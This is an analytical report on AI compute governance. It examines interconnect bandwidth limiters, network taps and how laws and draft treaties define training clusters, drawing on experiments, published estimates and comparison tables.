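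The trainer is harder to disperse than the generators. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning over 90 days, with 4.5 times as much compute going to generation as to training, as in INTELLECT-2. If the trainer runs at 30% of peak speed and the generators at 10%, the trainer needs about 3,100 Blackwell chips and the generators about 42,000. Only 7% of the chips would then need a fast cluster network. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) also recommends keeping the trainer on fast links and putting generators wherever chips are available.

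A limit on cluster size would affect such a trainer only if it were below 3,100 chips, and even then the developer could try to split the trainer into smaller ones. Miahi and Belilovsky combined DiLoCo with their compression method so that separate trainers exchanged only changes large enough to affect the next calculation. This reduced each exchange from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB for a 7-billion-weight model, and the results across four models matched those of ordinary DiLoCo. Based on the earlier estimate for Llama, each trainer would still need about 20 TB of memory for a trillion-weight model, which is more than one 72-chip Nvidia rack has. LoRA would remove most of this requirement because the trainer needs gradients and optimiser data only for the add-on.

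Reinforcement learning also depends on a strong pretrained model, but developers can reuse one for a long time. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and relied on post-training for 18 months of improvement. If a treaty stopped pretraining tomorrow, developers would still have such models. Some are also available to anyone. Fireworks AI, for example, describes a customer that applied reinforcement learning to Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights.

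## Tests of interconnect limits on real machines

Proposals for interconnect limits were based on calculation until 2026, when two teams built prototypes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin monitored the traffic between two servers as they trained and ran models. The engineering firm Amodo put a bandwidth limiter into separate network hardware. The results support the idea that ordinary training sends far more data between servers than inference does. It is much less clear whether one limit would suit the large systems companies now use.

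### From the fixed set to the limiter

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a working paper on building policy controls into AI chips. Its subtitle refers to exempting products from US export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had offered industry as an incentive three months earlier. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, mentions two mechanisms, a licence that a chip needs to keep working and the fixed set.

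*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how a fixed set of chips would work. The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod, and each chip accepts fast connections only from the other members. The pod can exchange very little data with anything outside it. A hardware security component called a root of trust checks the connections, and the chips stop working if they detect an unauthorised change.

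This makes repairs difficult, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a pod that accepts no new chips can't accept replacements. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question, along with the right pod size and bandwidth. They also describe a looser version, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and may communicate with only a set number of others. A regulator could raise or lower that number after the chips had left the factory.

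Both versions probably require new chips. Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction into the network so that governments could apply it to chips already in use. Equipment at the edge of each 128-chip pod would have a physical switch with two settings, about 400 Gb/s and 1 Mb/s. If governments later agreed that large training runs were safe, owners could lift the limit without replacing any chips.

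### Where the 1 Mb/s figure comes from

Scher and Thiergart started from the 131 GB/s that a Llama pod needs in each direction to exchange gradients. They assumed that a developer could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress the data 100-fold, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They set the limit at 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, to slow even that kind of training about 100-fold.

The inference estimate uses Meta's figure of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 H100s. At that rate, a 128-chip pod processes 40,000 tokens per second. Each token takes 17 bits, enough to number every entry in Llama's vocabulary, so the pod receives 85 KB/s. The limit therefore gives inference only about 50% more bandwidth than it needs. Training originally needed 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, but the allowance for low-communication methods and the hundredfold slowdown remove nearly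 all of that difference.

Scher and Thiergart also considered pipeline parallelism between pods. With 5,000 values per token, a 1 Mb/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Even if the developer compressed the activations 100-fold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

Other proposed limits vary widely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the fast cables between racks with connections of about 100 MB/s, or setting a limit of about 100 KB/s for systems that only produce text. The table shows how long it would take to transfer 810 GB, the size of Llama's weights and also of its gradient, at each limit.

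| Proposed by | Limit | Time for 810 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 1 GB/s | 14 minutes |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (cables between racks) | 100 MB/s | 2.3 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | 9 days |
| Scher and Thiergart | 125 KB/s | 75 days |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (text only) | 100 KB/s | 94 days |

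Replacing the cables with 100 MB/s connections would obstruct ordinary training but probably not low-communication training. Scher and Thiergart's example of low-communication training uses 13.1 MB/s, less than a seventh of that bandwidth.

### The two-server experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips, connected by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A small program on each server counted the data passing through the network port and sent the totals to a central database. Scher supervised the project, so it was not an independent test of his proposal.

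The training tests were a 400-step fine-tuning run of Llama 3.1 8B on a public collection of web text and the same kind of run with Mixtral 3.7B, a mixture-of-experts model. In the inference tests, Llama 2 70B responded to written instructions, Stable Diffusion XL generated 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images and Wan2.2 generated five-second videos.

| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2–3 GB/s on average |
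| Text inference | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, in widely spaced bursts |

Training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Some of the training traffic was weights, because the software split each model across both servers and had to gather the pieces during every step. Keeping a full copy on each server would have produced somewhat less traffic.

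Scher and Thiergart had raised the concern that image and video output might not fit under a limit designed for text. It did fit in the tests, but the servers were handling only one image request every two seconds. At 700 KB/s, that is about 1.4 MB per image, so a service producing one image per second would exceed 1 MB/s unless it compressed the images further.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed 1 MB/s both as a threshold for alerts and as a possible hard limit. Their monitor also flagged a low-communication training run. They published results for monitoring and alerts, but no timings for training under an enforced limit. In ordinary training, sending the 16 GB gradient of Llama 3.1 8B at 1 MB/s would take about 4.5 hours per step, so the 400-step run would take at least 74 days.

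### From four chips to a production system

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimated the traffic of a production model, DeepSeek-R1, which they say has 671 billion weights. Its gradient takes up 1.34 TB. If a training step lasts 10 seconds, each copy of the model has to send about 134 GB/s and receive the same amount. For inference, they assumed up to 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 MB/s for a group of 72 chips.

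Training still needs nearly 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference in this example. But a 72-chip rack serving this model at full speed would need 1.4 MB/s, which exceeds the 1 MB/s limit that worked in the experiment. At the same speed, one of Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip pods would need about 2.7 MB/s, more than 20 times their limit, mainly because inference is now so much faster than in Meta's 2024 tests.

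Negotiators could loosen the limit, but that would leave less room between inference and low-communication training. If developers could cut DeepSeek-R1's training traffic 10,000-fold, as Scher and Thiergart assume, training would need about 13 MB/s, only nine times as much as inference. Compressing the text sent during inference would widen the gap again. They think a token could probably shrink to less than one bit, which would bring the 72-chip group's inference traffic below 90 KB/s. However, a limit calculated for compressed text would require every operator to compress its text.

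Four chips running small models cannot show how a data centre with many kinds of traffic would behave. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, LoRA, non-AI work such as weather simulation, or research experiments, which use a large share of AI companies' chips.

The monitoring software also ran on the operator's own servers, so the operator controlled both the measurements and the reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin relaxed security to make the method easy to adopt as a confidence-building measure within one country, and they say this version is not ready for production. For treaties, Ansari recommends tamper-evident equipment, which lets inspectors see that someone has interfered with it. International nuclear inspections take this approach, which is easier to achieve than tamper-proof equipment. Software on the operator's server is not even tamper-evident without further safeguards.

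### Amodo's hardware limiter

Amodo's 2026 prototype limits traffic at the level of a tray, the removable part of a rack that holds a few chips. It does this with data processing units (DPUs), which are network adapters with their own processors. This moves enforcement out of the main servers' software, but inspectors would still have to verify the DPUs' settings and the cables around them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe Amodo's work as a success that supports their approach, but they give no speeds or workloads. Amodo's work is evidence that existing network hardware can enforce a limit, though the evidence that the limit separates training from inference still comes from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's four-chip experiment.

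A tray is also smaller than the group of chips that a treaty's drafters would probably want to isolate. Nvidia's 72-chip rack has 18 compute trays, which NVLink connects independently of the scale-out network. The rack could therefore still serve a large model with limiters on its scale-out adapters. But a limit of 1 MB/s per tray would allow 18 MB/s for the rack, so the rules would need to cap the total scale-out bandwidth for the whole NVLink domain.

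### What legitimate users would lose

Loading a model exceeded the 1 MB/s limit even in the small experiment, so inference needs an exemption. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, Llama would load in 16 seconds instead of 75 days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose either allowing infrequent bursts or sending weights through a server that the inspectors trust. The server would confirm that the operator may load the model before passing the weights to the chips. This gives inspectors more control than allowing bursts, but a company would have to put its weights, its most valuable secret, on a machine acceptable to a foreign government. Either arrangement would make it harder for a cloud company to switch chips between models as demand changes.

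A bandwidth limit between servers can slow a model that spans them. This did not arise in the two-server experiment because the text model ran on a single server, so its internal traffic never crossed the link between the two. Meta's inference test of Llama 3.1 405B, however, used 16 chips in two servers. Each token's activations take up about 32 KB, so a 1 MB/s limit between those servers would allow about 30 tokens per second, compared with the 5,000 that Meta achieved. The limiter therefore has to be placed outside the whole group of chips that serve one copy of the model, where it doesn't restrict traffic among them.

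Some services also process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. The first group must send the second the intermediate results it has stored, which for Llama are about half a megabyte per token. A 10,000-token prompt would produce about 5 GB, which takes nearly an hour and a half to send at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not account for optimisations of this kind. An operator could keep using them only if both groups were in the same pod.

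Larger pods would relieve these problems, but a limiter does not restrict training inside a pod. The next table estimates how much training three possible pods could do in 90 days with no outside connection. It assumes 400 TFLOPS per H100, as Scher and Thiergart do, and 40% of peak 16-bit speed for the other chips.

| Pod | Training in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 128 Nvidia H100s | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Huawei CloudMatrix, 384 chips | 9 × 10^23 FLOP |
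| Google Ironwood, 9,216 chips | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |

An Nvidia rack or a Huawei CloudMatrix system could supply training compute in the range of Covenant-72B, the largest training run done over the internet. Google's Ironwood pod could match Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-5, so a treaty that treated each scale-up domain as a permitted pod would barely restrict Google. A treaty that did restrict Google would require it to divide its domains, while Nvidia's racks and Huawei's CloudMatrix systems could stay whole.

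Scher and Thiergart expect the limits to do little harm to text services and small training runs, provided negotiators set them well and update them. They think blocking image and video work could be a significant loss, and suggest running it on certain pods with additional oversight. Scientific users might need a similar arrangement, since many simulations continuously exchange data between servers. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how any restriction in network equipment would affect work other than AI training.

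### Limiting traffic and reading it

A limiter measures only the volume of traffic, while a network tap copies the data so that a verifier can check what the chips were doing. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Ulyssean built a physical prototype in 2025 and Amodo built another in 2026.

For a language model, a tap might record the text entering a server and the answers leaving it. The verifier then uses a separate cluster to run the declared model on the same input and compares the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that operators first commit to a record of all the traffic, so they cannot alter it later. The verifier reruns random samples from this record in rooms with no outside network connection, which protects the operator's secrets.

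A network tap's position determines what it can record. As Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, traffic between chips may stay at a low level of the network and never reach a tap higher up. A tap at the entrance to a data centre, for example, would record customers' requests but could miss gradients passing between neighbouring racks. To cover all training traffic, taps would have to sit closer to the chips, where they would handle far more data.

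Taps could reveal things that a limiter cannot, such as which of two models a server is running. They might also help distinguish rollouts from customer requests, though the published prototypes do not establish this. Unlike a limiter, however, taps require the operator to let sensitive data into the verification system and somebody to supply chips for the reruns.

Inspectors could also try to recognise training from its patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers using these patterns identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the tests were in cloud systems whose users were not trying to disguise their work. With a bandwidth limiter, inspectors do not have to recognise training, because the limiter obstructs it however the operator describes the work.

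### Declared data centres and undeclared sites

Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider interconnect limits promising, while Rahman's simulations suggest that slow connections do little to prevent training. The two findings concern different chips, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin would add a limiter to servers in a data centre that the operator has declared and opened to verification, while Rahman asked whether inspectors could safely ignore chips that have only ordinary internet connections.

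Rahman's threefold cost estimate is also based on faster connections of 100 Mb/s, which is 12.5 times the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose and 100 times Scher and Thiergart's. It can therefore be true both that internet speeds are too fast to rule out training and that a much lower limit could obstruct it at sites where inspectors can enforce one.

MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart work, published a *Summary* (2026) of their paper. The *Summary* also covers tracking the location of chips, because hidden chips would escape any limiter. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* deals with the sites such tracking might miss, where developers could combine groups of chips too small to require registration under a draft agreement.

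## How to define a training cluster in law

Before inspectors can register a cluster or put a limiter around it, a treaty has to specify which chips belong to it. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, don't need to define a cluster because their thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are. Rules that depend on inspection are usually based on the hardware instead.

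### The definitions drafted so far

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government, including their location and total computing power. The order covered a cluster only if its machines were all in one data centre, were connected by data centre networking of over 100 Gb/s, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The connection could be indirect, so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.

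In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre and, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted, raised the network threshold to 300 Gb/s. Owners would have reported every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire within six months. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters and models. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on which the proposal was based.

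*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) has the strictest definition. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s if the chips are in the same place, have more than 25 Gb/s of total bandwidth between servers, or are networked to work together.

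| | US order (2023) | US proposal (2024) | Draft treaty (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place | Required | Not required | Sufficient |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gb/s, required | Over 300 Gb/s, required | Over 25 Gb/s in total, sufficient |
| Working together | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | Sufficient |
| Operations per second | 10^20 | Over 10^20 | Over 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Approximate number of H100s | 25,000–100,000 | 50,000–100,000 | More than 16 |
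| Owner's main duty | Report | Report quarterly | Declare and accept monitoring |

The table gives ranges because neither US text specified a number format. Performing 10^20 dense 16-bit operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, but the same rate of 8-bit operations takes only half as many. Counting sparsity halves the number of chips again, and only the 2024 proposal ruled out counting it.

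A more recent US draft used the size of a purchase instead. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) summarises press reports of a three-tier chip export rule. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had the lightest review, and larger projects would have needed prior US approval. If a single entity wanted more than 200,000 chips, its government would have had to give security assurances and the recipient to invest in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026.

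A law that counts chips by buyer doesn't need to define a network. One company's chips count together even if they are on different continents. But if two companies pool their chips for one training run, each company's chips are still counted separately.

### Co-location

Inspectors apply a co-location test by counting the chips at a site and checking its power supply and cooling. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

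Electricity use helps to find a site, but Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published error rates for this method.

A co-location test wrongly includes chips that share a building but nothing else. The draft treaty gives three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster. If three departments in one university building each owned such a server, they would together have a covered cluster, even if nobody had connected the servers. The same would apply to a commercial data centre where dozens of small firms rent space.

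The test does not cover training spread over several sites. Under the 2023 order, a company with two data centres of 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second each would have had no cluster to report, even if it trained one model on both. The word "site" also needs a definition, because a large campus may contain several buildings with separate power supplies.

### Shared network

To apply a network test, inspectors would examine cables, switches and port speeds, and trace which machines can reach one another. Cloud companies already record how their chips are connected, according to Ansari, but each company's records cover only its own machines.

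Neither US text specified whether its speed threshold applied to one port or to all of a machine's ports together. A server with eight 200 Gb/s ports can send 1,600 Gb/s in total, so it exceeds the 300 Gb/s threshold only if the ports count together. If they count separately, an owner could stay outside the rule by buying slower ports. By the earlier estimate, a model like Llama 3.1 405B needs only about 16 Gb/s per chip for its gradient exchange, so slower ports might not slow training much.

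The draft treaty does specify that bandwidth is added together, but this could make its definition too broad. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gb/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Yet 100 servers in separate homes, each with a 300 Mb/s connection, have a combined bandwidth of 30 Gb/s. Read literally, the definition could include them, although the reason for choosing 25 Gb/s suggests the drafters had individual connections in mind.

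A network test also wrongly includes unrelated users. Thousands of customers in a large cloud data centre may share one fast network without exchanging any data, yet they would all count as a single cluster because they are indirectly connected. The test also misses training that needs little communication if the links are slower than the threshold.

It is also unclear whether the 2024 proposal covers long-distance fibre. Its binding text refers to "data center networking", but the bureau's explanation of the same threshold uses only "networking". A company could argue that a cable between two cities is not data centre networking, so the bureau's decision to drop the single-data-centre requirement might have changed less than it seems.

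### Joint scheduling of one job

To find out whether chips are working on one job, inspectors would compare user accounts, billing records and logs from the scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. They would also look for regular transfers of gradients or weights between groups of chips. This approach comes closest to what a treaty is trying to control, because it is based on the training run rather than the building or the cables.

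Defining a cluster as the set of chips working on one training job is the hardest test to apply. The operator controls the logs, and a job can consist of separate programs that exchange files through ordinary storage. A cluster defined this way exists only while the job is running, so inspectors cannot install a bandwidth limiter around it in advance. Billing records help when one cloud company supplies all the chips, but they don't cover a company's own data centres or a customer who divides the work among several suppliers.

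The test can cover too many systems if it applies to every kind of work. The draft treaty refers to chips "networked to perform workloads together", which isn't limited to training. A small company that runs one chatbot on four H100s in each of five cities has 20 H100s working together. Limiting the phrase to training would exclude this company, but inspectors would then have to determine what the chips were doing.

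### Four cases

The next table shows how each test, applied separately, would group the chips, leaving aside computing thresholds. "SuperCluster" is Huawei's name for many supernodes joined into one system, such as the planned cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950 chips.

| Case | Co-location | Shared network | Joint scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei SuperCluster | One cluster, if all buildings on the site count together | One cluster | One cluster during a single large job, several if customers divide it |
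| Two campuses joined by fibre | Two clusters | One cluster, if long-distance fibre counts | One cluster while a job uses both |
| Training run over the internet | One group per participant | Separate groups, unless slow connections are added together | One cluster |
| Reinforcement-learning fleet | One cluster per site | Usually one cluster per site | One cluster, perhaps including chips that serve customers |

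The SuperCluster is the easiest case. At the speed Huawei announced for the Ascend 950, its chips would together perform about 2.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, more than twice the US thresholds. If they were packed as densely as in the full-size Atlas 950, they would need roughly 31,000 square metres and possibly several buildings. A strict single-building rule could therefore treat even this machine as several clusters.

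Without a co-location requirement, two campuses that each fall below the threshold would count together under the 2024 proposal if the fibre between them qualified. The fibre would hardly matter under the draft treaty, since any campus of this size would exceed 16 H100-equivalents by itself.

Whether the draft treaty would cover each participant in a training run over the internet separately depends on the age of the chips. INTELLECT-1 used servers with eight H100s each, so a single server would have been below the limit of 16 H100s' worth of computing power, but the run as a whole would count because the servers worked together. Covenant-72B's participants each supplied at least eight B200s, which together have more computing power than 16 H100s, so the treaty would cover each participant separately.

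The draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, but does not specify whether generating rollouts is part of that process. In INTELLECT-2, generation took 82% of the computing. If only the trainer's computing counted, the official total for such a run would be less than a fifth of the real total.

Cursor's arrangement would also be hard to classify, because the same pool of chips generated rollouts and served customers. A definition based on joint work might include the entire pool or only the chips generating rollouts at a given moment.

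### Why the draft treaty chose 16

Scher and colleagues matched the cluster threshold to their limits on training. Their treaty would leave runs below 10^22 FLOP alone, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and prohibit larger ones. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would reach 10^22 in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The owner of one undeclared group could therefore do small training runs, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

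They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because inspectors would have to find more and smaller groups, but they accept that the limit might have to fall to eight. The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book that argues for a halt to superintelligence, has a parallel treaty draft with the same limit and reasons.

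Measured in 16-bit operations, the limit is about 6,300 times lower than the 10^20 operations per second in the US texts. It would cover universities, hospitals and small companies that have no plans to train a frontier model. Each country would have to locate and consolidate its covered clusters within 120 days and update its register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would normally require 14 days' notice and approval, and even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

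Some owners would have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because many organisations already rent computers that way. It would be a bigger change for a hospital that keeps its chips on site to protect patient records.

The burden will also grow as chips improve. A server with eight Blackwell chips has about 20 H100-equivalents of computing power, so buying one ordinary server would already trigger the treaty. Two of Nvidia's Rubin chips would be enough, judging by the 8-bit speed that Huawei's comparison implies for them. The coalition's technical body could propose a higher limit, but this would allow more computing power at every undeclared site.

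A limit in H100-equivalents lets an owner have more chips if they are weaker, which a limit on chips per domain does not. The draft names the 72-chip Nvidia rack and CloudMatrix as examples, and both are far above the limit. Rahman estimates CloudMatrix's computing power at 230 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, about a quarter less than SemiAnalysis's estimate.

### Training on hardware below the threshold

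Rahman concluded in May 2026 that distributed training could exceed every existing compute threshold on hardware below every proposed registration limit, though it would cost more than training in one place. The draft treaty prohibits such a run, since it counts chips that work together and forbids owners from splitting a cluster to avoid the rules. But inspectors would have no register of the small groups of chips and might never learn that they were connected.

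Rahman's first remedy is to count memory as well as computing power. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them can hold a large model while staying below a limit on operations per second. His rule would cover any group that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or high-bandwidth memory (1,280 GB). He estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, which would give investigators more sites to find.

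He expects little burden on ordinary users, noting that a standard eight-chip server has 640 GB of memory. That figure is correct for H100 servers, but a server with eight Blackwell chips has about 1.5 TB. The memory rule would still add nothing to its owner's duties, because the server already exceeds the computing limit.

The other remedies aim to find hidden chips:

- **Chip registry.** Owners would report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 km away. Most existing chips cannot do this.
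- **Whistleblower rewards.** A run spread over many sites needs more people to install and maintain it, any of whom could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports has passed the Senate, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. He would extend the idea to unauthorised training.
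- **Challenge inspections.** Inspectors would visit suspected sites at short notice. Evidence from one site could reveal others, but some training methods continue when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites together.

He also expects financial investigators to notice large purchases of chips. The next table gives his ratings of the main measures, including two he rejects. He based the ratings on judgement rather than tests.

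| Measure | Against non-state developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

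No measure rates higher than medium against a state, the case that matters most for a treaty between the United States and China. A government can protect its own programme from domestic police and silence potential whistleblowers. Rahman therefore relies on combining several measures with conventional intelligence. He rejects bandwidth caps on public internet connections, which are too widespread to police, but his objection does not cover limiters inside declared data centres.

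### Combining the tests

The 2023 order covered only clusters that had co-location, a fast network and high computing power. This kept the number of affected companies very small, but an owner could avoid the order by failing any one condition. Under the draft treaty, any one connection is enough, so evasion is harder but many harmless groups of chips qualify.

A treaty could use each test for a different duty instead of combining them into one definition. Co-location suits registration, because inspectors need an address to visit. The network test suits limiters, which have to be installed around a known set of cables. Joint scheduling suits the prohibition itself, so that a developer who trains one model across several sites breaks the same rule as one who uses a single building. Counting all the chips one entity controls, as the withdrawn export rule did, would help inspectors notice an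 owner with many small sites.

The duties could also grow with the number of chips. A university with 20 H100-equivalents might only have to register them and report any transfer, while an owner with 10,000 would have to accept limiters and regular inspections. Scher and colleagues consider phasing in their treaty in a similar way, starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and moving to those above 10,000 over the next 30. They warn that a gradual start would give states more opportunity to hide chips. Permanent tiers would carry a related risk, because small sites would receive the least attention and so would appeal most to evaders.
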